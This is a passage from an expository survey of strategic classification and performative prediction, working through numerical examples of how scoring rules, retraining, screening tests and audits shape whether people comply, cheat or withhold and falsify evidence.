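- Cheating beats doing nothing if c ≤ r(Q − P₀)/κ.

An agent complies if its cost meets the first two conditions. It cheats if its cost is too high for the second condition but meets the third. Otherwise it does nothing. Nobody cheats if

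Q − P₀ ≤ κ(P₁ − P₀).

When compliance improves an agent's chance of reward, this means that if cheating brings a given fraction of that improvement, it must cost at least that fraction of what compliance costs. Penn and Patty divide both sides by P₁ − P₀ to get a minimum value for κ. That minimum doesn't hold when compliance lowers the chance of reward, as in one of their examples below.

If cheating cost everyone the same, either all non-compliers would cheat or none would. Penn and Patty make the cost proportional so that some people can comply while others cheat and others do neither.

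In the earlier cheating example, κ is 40%. Scores average 0 for doing nothing, 1.75 for cheating and 2 for complying, each with a standard deviation of 1. The stakes are 3, and costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so half of the agents would comply unprompted.

If cheating were impossible, a cut at 1 would lead 98% of agents to comply. When agents can cheat, no rule can get more than 69% to comply. Reaching 69% requires a cut at about 1.88, halfway between the average scores of cheats and compliers, because the designer now has to make complying more attractive than cheating. That cut is only 55% accurate.

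The most accurate single cut is at 1.11. At that cut, cheating improves an agent's chances 89% as much as complying would, at 40% of the cost. About 65% of agents comply, and nearly all the rest cheat.

### Why a second cut can help

Penn and Patty found a slightly more accurate rule that refuses only agents who score between −0.04 and 1.28. They call it an outer two-cut rule.

| | Reward scores above 1.11 | Refuse only scores from −0.04 to 1.28 |
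|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward if the agent complies | 81% | 78% |
| Chance of reward if the agent cheats | 74% | 72% |
| Chance of reward if the agent does nothing | 13% | 58% |
| Compliance | 65% | 63% |
| Cheating | 35% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 62% |

Rewarding the lowest scores helps almost nobody except agents who do nothing. Cheating used to raise an agent's chances by 61 percentage points over doing nothing and now raises them by only 13, so the agents with the highest costs stop cheating. The advantage of complying over cheating falls only from 7.4 points to 6.7, so nearly as many agents comply.

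The designer gains because agents who do nothing are easier to classify than cheats, whose scores are much like compliers' scores. Out of 1,000 agents, the two-cut rule correctly refuses 125 instead of 93 and correctly rewards 496 instead of 525, which is about four more correct decisions in total.

Penn and Patty's third theorem states that for a common family of score distributions, the best rule has either one cut or two. It covers the same range of designers as their single-cut theorem. The family includes bell curves with different averages and the same standard deviation. More generally, the density of scores for each kind of conduct must have the form

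h(s) × e^(a + bT(s)),

where h and T are the same for all three kinds, T always rises or always falls with the score, and only a and b depend on conduct.

The proof works like the one for a single cut, except that the change in the designer's payoff from rewarding slightly more agents at a score s is now a weighted sum of three densities instead of two. The weights include the effect on what agents choose to do. Dividing by the density for agents who do nothing leaves the sign unchanged. In the example, this gives

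Xe^(2s − 2) + Ye^(1.75s − 1.53) + Z.

The middle term comes from cheating. It allows the expression to turn once and therefore to change sign twice.

Under the two-cut rule in the example, X is about 1.58, Y about −1.40 and Z about 0.08. Y is negative because rewarding a cheat is a mistake and also leads more agents to cheat. Rewarding an agent who does nothing is a mistake too, but Z is positive because the reward keeps enough other agents from cheating to outweigh that mistake.

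The limit of two cuts depends on the shape of the distributions. If cheats all copied the same template, their scores might vary less than other agents' scores, in which case the theorem would no longer apply. Penn and Patty note that the best rule may then reward several separate bands of scores.

### A band that attracts cheats

In their other example with cheating, the designer gains by encouraging it. Cheating costs 60% as much as complying, and scores average 0 for doing nothing, 1.5 for cheating and 2 for complying. The stakes of 4 and the costs, with an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, are the same as in their example without cheating, so 16% of agents would again comply unprompted. (Penn and Patty's notation presents the second 0.5 as a variance, but their figures reproduce only if it is a standard deviation. As a variance, it would make unprompted compliance 24%.)

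The best single cut is negative, meaning that it rewards scores below the cut, which is at about −1.5. Penn found that this can also happen without cheating. A more accurate rule, which Penn and Patty call an inner two-cut rule, rewards only scores from 0.85 to 1.08. The table also includes the best positive cut, which they don't report.

| | Reward scores above 0.82 | Reward scores below −1.5 | Reward scores from 0.85 to 1.08 |
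|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward if the agent complies | 88% | 0.02% | 5.4% |
| Chance of reward if the agent cheats | 75% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Chance of reward if the agent does nothing | 21% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Compliance | 94% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Cheating | 6% | About 0% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | 88% |

When the rule rewards only scores within the band, cheats are the most likely to get the reward and compliers the least likely. Most compliers score above the band, and most agents who do nothing score below it. The published cutoffs are rounded, so they give 17.4% cheating instead of 18%. About 94 of the 174 cheats in every 1,000 agents would have complied without any incentive.

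Suppose an agent would gain 0.2 from complying, however it is classified. To make the agent do nothing, the negative cut has to create an incentive that outweighs the whole 0.2. The band can make the agent cheat with a smaller incentive, because in this model a cheat keeps 60% of the gain, or 0.12, and gives up only 0.08. Under the band, the agent's expected payoff is about 0.41 from complying, 0.44 from cheating and 0.23 from doing nothing, so it cheats.

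The band therefore discourages the same number of compliers with a smaller difference in the chances of reward. Under the band, cheats are 2.6 percentage points more likely than compliers to get the reward, whereas the negative cut gives doing nothing a 6.4-point advantage. This smaller difference lets the band give out slightly fewer undeserved rewards, and a few of its rewards go to compliers. Out of 1,000 agents, the band wrongly rewards 58 and wrongly refuses 62, compared with 60 and 65 under the negative cut.

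This depends on the questionable assumption that agents who value complying get 60% of the same private benefit from cheating. Someone who files an honest tax return because they value honesty presumably doesn't get that much satisfaction from forging one. If such agents gained nothing privately from cheating, 11% of agents would comply under the band instead of 6.5%, and the band's accuracy would fall to 84%, below that of the negative cut.

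The two examples also show why maximizing accuracy can lead a designer either to discourage cheating or to encourage it. Cheats and agents who do nothing both count as non-compliers, so the designer cares which they do only if it affects compliance or makes agents easier to classify. In the first example, cheats are hard to tell from compliers, so the designer gains by discouraging them. In the second, cheating draws agents away from compliance, which helps the designer because non-compliance is already common.

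### Designers who care what agents do

Economists found a similar pattern in contracts for workers. In an example by Grossman and Hart (1983), a worker chooses among three levels of effort and an employer sees one of three levels of output. Higher output is always better evidence of higher effort. The cheapest way to get the middle level of effort is to pay nothing for low output, 0.94 for medium output and 0.77 for high output. High output earns less than medium output because the employer has to deter the worker from choosing more effort as well as less.

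But no employer in this model would want that contract. Monahan and Vemuri proved in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts* (1987) that with three levels of output, an employer who values output always does better by asking for a different level of effort. A designer who wants only accuracy has no comparable interest in what agents do, so this result doesn't rule out the band.

The firm in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model of gaming and improvement has such an interest. It gains from accepting qualified people, loses from accepting unqualified ones, and neither gains nor loses from refusing anyone. The model allows only a single positive cut, but a firm with these aims would not choose Penn and Patty's band even if it could. Out of 1,000 agents, the band rewards about 3 compliers and 58 non-compliers, while the positive cut at 0.82 rewards 831 compliers and 42 non-compliers.

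### How strong the case for two cuts is

Penn and Patty verified that each two-cut rule is more accurate than every single-threshold rule in the same example. They also compared each rule numerically with other two-cut rules and found none better, but they haven't proved that it is the best of all. Their theorem makes a better rule less likely, because the search involves only two numbers.

The gains are smaller than they appear in the published tables. Before rounding, accuracy rises from 61.7% to 62.1% in the first example and from 87.5% to 88.1% in the second. A small error in estimating how much effort cheating takes could cancel such a gain. If cheating in the second example took 50% as much effort as complying, instead of 60%, the same band would be 86.8% accurate, and the designer would do better with the negative cut.

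Penn and Patty (2026) note that agents must also be able to anticipate how the rule will classify them. Under the band, agents would have to notice differences of two or three percentage points in their chances of reward. Some might instead comply and then make a few deliberate mistakes to get a middling score, which would undermine the band just as deliberate failure would undermine a negative cut.

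Organizations have nevertheless selected people whose scores fall in a middle band. In *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a city that interviewed police applicants only if they scored between 20 and 27 on a test of cognitive ability. Robert Jordan had scored 33. The city argued that overqualified officers would get bored and leave, and the court accepted the upper limit as rational, "even if unwise," without requiring evidence that high scorers left sooner. But the city was screening for a trait and had a reason to think the highest scores were a bad sign. In Penn and Patty's example, the highest scores are the best evidence of compliance, so rejecting the people who earn them is much harder to defend.

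People are reluctant to pay most for middling results, even when doing so would encourage effort. In *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game*, Flannery and Roberts (2018) had students write contracts for agents whose effort turned low profits into medium ones but didn't affect the chance of high profits. The best contract paid most for medium profits. 15% of contracts did so when the agents were human, compared with 33% when the agents were computers programmed to maximize their earnings. In a survey afterwards, several students said they doubted that human agents would respond rationally, and a few seemed worried about fairness.

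Leaving middling scores undecided may be easier to justify than refusing them while rewarding lower ones. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, studied this option for fixed labels. In a version of their example, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, agents with positive scores are qualified, and agents will game to raise their scores by up to 1. With a cutoff at 0, the quarter of agents who start between −1 and 0 game the rule and are accepted. If the designer instead leaves scores between −1 and 1 undecided, those agents can't reach an accepted score, so they don't game. The designer must pay for a closer look at everyone left undecided, which is worthwhile if each look costs less than half as much as an error.

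Qualified agents who start between 0 and 1 still have to game the rule to be accepted. But Alkarmi and colleagues keep the underlying classifier fixed. As in the school example, a designer who was able to move the cutoff could raise it to 1 and avoid both the errors and the closer looks.

A designer who adopted Penn and Patty's inner band would find it hard to stick to. About 94% of the agents who score in the band haven't complied, so after seeing the scores, the designer could raise accuracy from 88% to more than 93% by refusing everyone.

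## Retraining, commitment and steering

The negative rule in the running example is just as hard to stick to. It rewards scores below about −1.4, and 13% of agents comply. Suppose the designer collects data under that rule and then fits a new one, treating the 13% compliance rate as fixed. The odds against compliance are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7 to 1, so the most accurate rule is a positive one with a cutoff at 0.5 + ln 6.7, or about 2.4, and the designer abandons the negative rule.

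The new cut is 87% accurate on the existing data, compared with 80% for the negative rule. But once agents learn about it, they again have a small reason to comply. Compliance rises to 36%, the cut rejects most of the new compliers, and accuracy falls to 67%.

The same thing would happen at any compliance rate. Higher scores are always better evidence of compliance in this model, so the rule that best fits a given set of data is never a negative rule, one that rewards low scores and refuses high ones. A designer who wants accuracy can keep a negative rule only by committing to it.

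### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) made this distinction precise in the article that founded the field of performative prediction. Write θ for a rule, D(θ) for the data that people produce under it, and Risk(θ, D) for the rule's average loss on data D. The loss can simply be the share of errors. The performative risk of a rule is its loss on the data it produces itself:

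PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A rule θ_S is performatively stable if, for every other rule θ,

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)).

A rule θ_O is performatively optimal if, for every other rule θ,

Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The stability test compares rules on fixed data, whereas the optimality test compares them on the data each rule produces. A designer who chooses a rule first and sticks to it would make the second comparison. In the running example, the negative cut at −1.4 is optimal but not stable.

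Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. A designer can check stability using only the data that the current rule produces, but checking optimality requires knowing what people would do under every alternative rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the data a designer sees under such a rule never give a reason to change it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warned in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable rules can be far from optimal.

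A simplified version of an example by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows how a stable forecast can differ from the optimal one. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast adds 2 points to the true chance. The forecaster wants the smallest average squared error. A forecast of 75% is stable, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. But the optimal forecast is about 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

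### Learning and steering

A designer can thus reduce its errors in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with a simple identity. If φ is the rule now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new rule's loss on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in that loss once people respond to the new rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the bracketed term "steering".

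Suppose the designer in the running example currently rewards nobody, so that 23% of agents comply. The table applies the identity to three alternatives.

| Rule | Errors on today's data | Change once agents respond | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward nobody | 22.7% | 0 | 22.7% |
| Reward scores above 1.7 | 20.6% | +25.8 points | 46.4% |
| Reward scores above −0.1 | 44.8% | −23.5 points | 21.3% |
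| Reward scores below −1.4 | 28.7% | −8.5 points | 20.2% |

The cut at 1.7 fits today's data best but does worst in practice. It raises compliance to 58% but refuses 77% of compliers. The cuts at −0.1 and −1.4 fit today's data worse than rewarding nobody does, but they compensate by steering agents, the first towards compliance and the second away from it.

### Refitting again and again

Organizations commonly respond to changing data by retraining their predictive models on the latest data. Suppose the designer in the running example observes 80% compliance and chooses the most accurate rule for that rate. The cut is 0.5 − ln 4, or −0.89, the same as for agents whose records put the chance of compliance at 80%, and the reward gap is 0.158. Compliance is then worthwhile at costs up to 5 × 0.158, or 0.79. Since costs average 0.75, only 52% of agents now comply. The designer then fits a new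 rule to the 52% rate, and the process repeats.

| Compliance in the data | Best-fitting cut | Accuracy on that data | Δ | Compliance under the new cut | Accuracy under the new cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.89 | 81% | 0.158 | 52% | 59% |
| 52% | 0.44 | 69% | 0.382 | 88% | 71% |
| 88% | −1.47 | 88% | 0.065 | 33% | 38% |
| 33% | 1.19 | 73% | 0.308 | 79% | 52% |

When most agents comply, a lenient cut fits the data best, but leniency removes much of the reason to comply. Compliance then falls, so a stricter cut fits better, and this restores the incentive. The next four rounds produce compliance rates of 55%, 87%, 35% and 80%, which returns the designer to its starting point. Each new rule looked at least 69% accurate when the designer adopted it, but accuracy averages 55% over the four rounds in the table, compared with 77% for rewarding nobody.

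Refitting would leave one compliance rate unchanged. It raises a very low rate and lowers a very high one. Because the rate after refitting varies smoothly with the rate before it, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used this kind of argument in 1954 to show that a published forecast can come true even though it influences events.

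In the running example, the two rates are equal at about 71%. The best-fitting cut is then −0.41, with 75% accuracy. Retraining doesn't settle there, because agents respond too strongly. If compliance starts one percentage point above that level, the next rule moves it to about 1.8 points below, and the one after that to more than 3 points above.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle. It uses three quantities:

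- ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes.
- β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss.
- γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best fit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if that ratio is below one. Under further conditions on the loss, the stable rule is close to the optimal one when people respond weakly. The theorem does not apply directly to the running example, because counting errors is not a smooth enough loss, but the factor of 1.8 there plays the same role as εβ/γ.

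A more cautious designer could settle at the stable rule, for example by fitting each new cut to the average of the last assumed compliance rate and the newly observed one. Starting from 80%, the assumed rate would then go to 66%, 73% and 71%, and stay close to that.

Even so, a designer who can commit to a cut can get a better positive rule than any that retraining would settle on. The best positive cut, at −0.1, leads 81% of agents to comply and is 79% accurate, both higher than under the stable rule. Keeping it requires commitment because, once 81% comply, a lower cut would fit the data better. Commitment also makes the negative rule possible, which is slightly more accurate still.

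### A trap that needs no commitment

Retraining can also settle on a bad rule. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed how this can happen in a 1993 model of hiring. Workers decide whether to invest in skills, and employers see only an imperfect signal of whether they did. If employers expect few members of a group to have invested, they demand a very strong signal before giving one of them a good job. Few workers can produce such a signal even if they invest, so investing isn't worthwhile. Few members of the group therefore invest, which confirms the employers' expectation.

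Another group with the same costs can face a lower standard and invest much more, because employers expect it to. Penn and Patty note that in Coate and Loury's model, policies such as affirmative action can end these discriminatory beliefs or sustain them, depending on the policies' design.

The scores in the running example can produce the same trap if compliance costs more. Suppose costs average 1.68, as they did for agents with bad records in the earlier example. Three rules are then stable, and retraining can settle at two of them:

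| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance the designer expects | 5% | 57% |
| Best-fitting cut | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of reward if the agent complies | 0.7% | 78% |
| Chance of reward if not | 0.03% | 41% |
| Resulting compliance | 5% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% |

The third stable rule is a cut at about 1.8, which leads 22% of agents to comply, but retraining moves away from it after the slightest disturbance. Retraining leads to the lenient rule if compliance starts between about 22% and 78%, and to the strict rule if it starts outside that range. Starting above 78% leads to the strict rule because the designer first becomes so lenient that compliance collapses.

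This trap can arise even if nobody wants low compliance or foresees how agents will respond. The strict rule also rewards only high scores, so it doesn't look perverse the way a negative cut does.

The designer needs only a temporary commitment to escape. They can hold the cut at 0.5, which leads 59% of these agents to comply, and resume ordinary retraining once the agents have adjusted. Retraining then leads to the lenient rule. Until the agents adjust, though, the designer has to accept a rule that looks much less accurate than the one it replaces.

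### Accurate predictions of bad outcomes

Forecasts can have the same effect without giving or withholding any reward. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) modeled people who risk a shared loss unless enough of them cooperate. Suppose three neighbors each have property worth 1, and each can help maintain a flood barrier at a cost of 0.2. If fewer than two help, there is a 40% chance that all three lose everything.

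If a neighbor believes a forecast of what the others will do, that neighbor helps only when exactly one of the others is expected to help. In that case, helping means a loss of 0.2 but prevents an expected loss of 0.4. If nobody else will help, one person's effort is wasted, and if both others will, it is unnecessary.

A forecast that Ann and Ben will help and Carl won't therefore comes true, and the three neighbors end up with 2.6 between them after costs. A forecast that nobody will help also comes true and leaves them with 1.8 on average. Both forecasts are 100% accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either one.

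Retraining makes the bad outcome far more likely in large groups. In Góis and colleagues' model, the retrained forecaster predicts that everyone will do what they did last time. People cooperate only if they think the group is exactly one cooperator short, and a random first forecast for a large group is rarely exactly that. So usually nobody cooperates, the next forecast is that nobody will, and nobody does. Góis and colleagues proved that the probability that cooperation doesn't fall to zero within two rounds shrinks at least as fast as one over the group size.

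That theorem assumes everyone belongs to a single group and fully believes the forecast. In simulations with 20 agents on a network, agents lost trust in a forecaster that made mistakes. Forecasters trained for accuracy still produced very little cooperation unless a group needed only 20% or 30% of its members to cooperate. Forecasters trained to increase welfare produced more cooperation but made more errors, and training them required access to the agents' decision rule, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

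Calibration, a common requirement for forecasts, doesn't prevent bad outcomes either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proved that forecasts with a strong form of this property are performatively stable when the loss is squared error, but showed that they can still be poor.

In his example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. Always forecasting 0% would reduce the error to 0.01 because the event would almost never happen, and always forecasting 100% would reduce it equally because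 the event would almost always happen. Squared error doesn't distinguish between these two forecasts, even if the event is harmful, such as a bankruptcy.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) warns that a medical prediction can stay accurate because doctors act on it. For example, a model might correctly predict that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner than others, leading doctors to stop giving them radiotherapy. If fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slower-growing ones, this decision shortens those patients' lives. They still die sooner than others, as the model predicted, so checking its accuracy after deployment would not reveal the harm. Detecting it requires comparing these patients with similar ones whom doctors treated without using the model.

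### Whether real designers commit

Few organizations announce a rule and keep to it when their data favor another, and many don't model how people will respond. This is a serious objection to the negative rule as a prediction about practice, because a designer who refits to the latest data will abandon the rule and is more likely to end up in a cycle or in Coate and Loury's trap.

However, a designer can reach an optimal rule without a model of how people behave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods in which the designer deploys a slightly different rule, measures the loss after people have responded, and uses the result to choose the next rule. The designer then only has to commit to leaving each version in place long enough for people to adapt, and to judging it by the loss measured afterwards. A large platform that constantly runs experiments on its users can do this, and so can software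 that trains a judge together with the models it judges.

In the running example, this kind of trial and error can lead to the negative rule. Suppose the designer starts by rewarding nobody, which is 77.3% accurate. Rewarding scores above 3 would reduce accuracy to 74.5%, because it encourages agents to comply but then refuses nearly all of them. Rewarding scores below −3 instead would raise accuracy slightly from the starting point, to 77.4%. Moving that cutoff up to −2 would increase it to 78.6%, and moving it to −1.4 would increase it to 79.8%. Each of these steps improves accuracy, so the designer could arrive at a rule that discourages compliance without intending to.

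A designer who starts at the best positive cut, −0.1, and tries only small changes will stay there, because every small change reduces accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this kind of local search can miss the best rule, and they describe methods that explore more widely.

The designer would need to learn the true conduct of about three million agents under each rule for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 77.3% to 77.4% at the 5% significance level. Testing a jump straight to −2 would require only about 16,000 under each. Some platforms have enough users for either test, but they often can't observe what those users did.

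Steering can also make it harder to learn from data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a sample of people who have already reacted to earlier predictions. In one example, a German employment agency gives training places to job seekers with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, some of these people find jobs, and the agency can no longer see what would have happened without the training. Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how much worse such a model can perform on the wider population than on its sample. These limits become looser as the predictions affect more people, but they describe the worst case, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

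A designer also needs enough influence over people to steer them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this influence performative power and measure it by how far a firm can change people's data, on average, through its choice of rule. In a simple model of competition that they review, a monopoly has the most performative power, and a firm gains more by tailoring its predictions to individuals. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. By this reasoning, a tax office can discourage compliance much more effectively than one of many competing lenders, whose applicants can go elsewhere.

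Online platforms can have considerable power of this kind. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result further down the page diverted as much as 66% of its traffic. But clicking on a different link takes almost no effort, so these experiments are weak evidence of how far a platform could change conduct that is expensive, such as paying tax or repaying a loan.

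## Screening, audits and stakes that keep compliance worthwhile

In most of the models so far, the designer could change only the rule that turns scores into rewards. Banks and tax offices can usually also decide what evidence people must produce, how often to check it, and how much depends on the result. These choices matter even when the designer's aims rule out a reversed incentive, because the incentive to comply may still be weak.

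### Tests that only one type will take

Suppose a lender wants to lend only to reliable people but can't tell who they are. A loan is worth 5 to anyone. The lender asks applicants for detailed household accounts, and each year of accounts costs a reliable person 1 to put together and an unreliable person 3. If the lender asks for one year, everyone applies. If it asks for two years, the accounts cost reliable people 2 and unreliable people 6, so only reliable people apply. If it asks for six years, nobody applies.

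The two-year requirement is incentive-compatible because each type does best by choosing what the lender intended for it. It works only because the accounts cost the two types different amounts. If they cost everyone 2 a year, either both types would meet a given requirement or neither would.

A menu of options can separate people in the same way. Suppose an insurer takes €100 off the premium of any driver who agrees to pay the first €1,000 of a claim. A careful driver with a 5% chance of an accident expects to pay €50 towards claims and accepts the offer, while a careless driver with a 15% chance expects to pay €150 and refuses. If drivers don't mind risk, any discount between €50 and €150 would separate them, but the insurer has to know both accident rates to find that range.

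Reliable borrowers spend 2 on the lender's test to prove something that was already true. The lender could reduce this waste by asking for slightly more than 20 months of accounts, the least that keeps unreliable people away. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) designs such tests for evidence that people can manipulate, and calls them ordeals.

Both examples treat the label as fixed. A test encourages compliance only if complying makes the test easier to pass, as it would if paying bills on time made the accounts easier to produce.

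### Giving manipulable data less weight

Gaming doesn't always destroy information. If better candidates always find it easier to raise their scores, they can raise them further than others do, and the designer can still tell candidates apart. Scores become less informative when people also differ in how well they game, for reasons unrelated to what the designer wants to know. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this case in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

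Their designer chooses an amount instead of a yes or no. For example, a college might set each student's scholarship according to a test score, and want it to match the student's aptitude. A student's score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the score without gaming, γ is the student's gaming ability, m is how easy the test is to game, and β is the weight that the college gives the score. The more weight the score has, the more students game it.

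In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and aptitude and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the college corrects for the average amount of gaming, its average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to aptitude. The second comes from differences in gaming ability, which the college mistakes for differences in aptitude.

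| Weight on the score | How the college might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | It fits data from before the score counted | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It refits until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 is performatively stable, and a weight of 0.59 is performatively optimal. At the stable weight, the college is already making the best use of the scores it sees, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no direct harm, but it reduces gaming, which makes every score more informative.

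The lower weight is hard to stick to. When the college uses 0.59, the weight that best fits its own data is 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the error to 0.26 if students didn't react, but the error would rise to 0.37 once they did. The college therefore has to commit to a lower weight than the one that best fits its data.

To find the right weight, the college must know how strongly students respond and how much their gaming ability varies. The most able students lose out, because their scholarships reflect their ability less than the data would justify. A college or bank with many competitors may be unable to give the data less weight, since rivals that use it fully would make better decisions about the same people. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to intervene in such markets. Their advice can also reverse if the designer mainly values gaming ability, as an employer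 might if skill at preparing for tests carried over to the job.

### Evidence that people withhold

Some applicants to American colleges take both main admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. A college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, call a classifier truthful if applicants can never turn a rejection into an acceptance by withholding information.

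Suppose 100 applicants have a low SAT score and a high ACT score, and 20 of them are qualified. Another 60 took only the ACT and did well, and 42 of them are qualified. If nobody could hide a score, the college would accept only the second group and make 38 mistakes. But applicants in the first group can hide their SAT scores and look just like the second. The college must then either accept both groups and make 98 mistakes, or reject both and make 62. Rejecting both is more accurate, so 42 qualified applicants who hid nothing lose their places.

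The extra 24 mistakes occur because applicants can withhold scores. Requiring the rule to be truthful adds no more mistakes. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that for any rule, some truthful rule gives every applicant the result they would have got under the original rule by withholding whatever hurt them.

The researchers tested the idea on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the entries at random to represent data missing for innocent reasons, then simulated applicants who withheld anything that hurt their chances. The ordinary method in the table fills each gap with a typical value. The truthful method represents every feature by non-negative numbers and gives none of them a negative weight, so leaving a feature out can't raise an applicant's score.

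| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, strategic applicants | Truthful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The truthful method would have lost between 0.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy with honest applicants, while the ordinary method lost between 9 and 28 points with strategic ones. The strategic applicants were simulated and always found the best report, so real losses might be smaller.

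The designer needs honest data to train such a rule, which may be hard to get once people have learned to withhold information. The rule also disadvantages applicants with real gaps in their records. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare them to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history, and consider the problem partly inevitable, since a rule that accepted people with no data would have to accept everyone.

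### Evidence that people falsify

Carmakers have used "defeat devices" that reduce a car's emissions only during testing. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator that announces a test and a manufacturer that can secretly falsify what the test measures. Larger falsifications cost the manufacturer more.

The regulator's best test sets the pass mark above the true standard, and manufacturers falsify the results of cars that meet the standard so that those cars pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. The school that raised its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 relied on qualified candidates to respond the same way.

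Raising the pass mark is enough only if falsifying results is expensive. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's numerical example, approval is worth 1, and cars are spread evenly from 3 units worse than the standard to 2 units better. Falsifying a result by d units costs k × d/(1 + d).

| k | Pass mark | Chance of approval if the car meets the standard | Chance if it falls just short | Worst car with any chance |
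|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 above the standard | 100% | 0% | None below the standard |
| 1.3 | 2 above | 100% | 13% | 1.3 below |
| 1 | 2 above | 80% | 13% | 2 below |

When k is 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark is too low to keep out every dirty car. The maker of a car just short of the standard could fake a perfect result for 0.87 and come out 0.13 ahead. To prevent this, the regulator gives such a car a 13% chance of approval if its maker doesn't falsify the result. For a similar reason, Penn and Patty's outer two-cut rule rewarded some agents who did nothing. When k is 1, the regulator also turns down a fifth of the cars that meet the standard. If it approved all of them, it would have to give even the dirtiest cars some chance of approval to stop their makers from falsifying results.

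The best test makes honesty the best choice for everyone when applicants can withhold data, but not when they can falsify it. Withholding a score costs every applicant nothing, so the regulator can't use it to tell them apart. Falsifying a dirty car's result costs more than falsifying a clean car's, because the result has to be changed more, and the regulator can use that difference to screen.

Makers of compliant cars pay for this. When k is 1.3, a manufacturer whose car barely meets the standard spends 0.87 on falsification to win an approval worth 1. The regulator must know what falsification costs and commit to the test, but Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that it gains nothing more by also committing to how it will act on the results. If falsification is free and the regulator has no way of detecting it, no test can separate clean cars from dirty ones, and the regulator can only approve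 all of them or none.

### Audits and penalties

Auditing makes false evidence less worthwhile. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that a designer who can change only the classifier has to give less weight to any feature that is easy to fake, even if it predicts well among honest people. If the designer can also check claims, they may be able to keep using the feature.

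In their example, a loan applicant is one point short of acceptance. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0, and getting caught in a lie −1, so getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than a successful lie. Earning a credential reduces the applicant's payoff by 0.6, overstating income by 0.3, and overstating assets by 0.2. The risk of getting caught reduces the expected payoff of a lie further, by twice the chance of detection.

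| | No audits | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant lies about assets when the chance of detection is 5%, but earns the credential when it is 40%. The lender could get the same result with fewer audits. Lying about assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so a 20% chance of losing 2 is enough to deter it. A 15% chance is enough to deter lying about income. The lender has to audit both claims, because the applicant would lie about income if it checked only assets.

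Finding the best way to allocate a limited number of audits is computationally intractable in general when different people can fake different combinations of features. Audits also can't make people improve if improving costs too much. If the credential cost more than 1, an applicant deterred from lying would give up rather than earn it.

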